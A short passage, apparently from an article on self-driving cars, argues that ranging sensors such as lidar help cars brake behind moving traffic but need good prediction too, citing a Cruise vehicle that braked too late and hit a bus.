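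The argument for a ranging sensor is therefore stronger for cars, especially for braking behind moving traffic, but a car with such a sensor also needs good predictions. Cruise's cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the one that hit the bus still braked too late.
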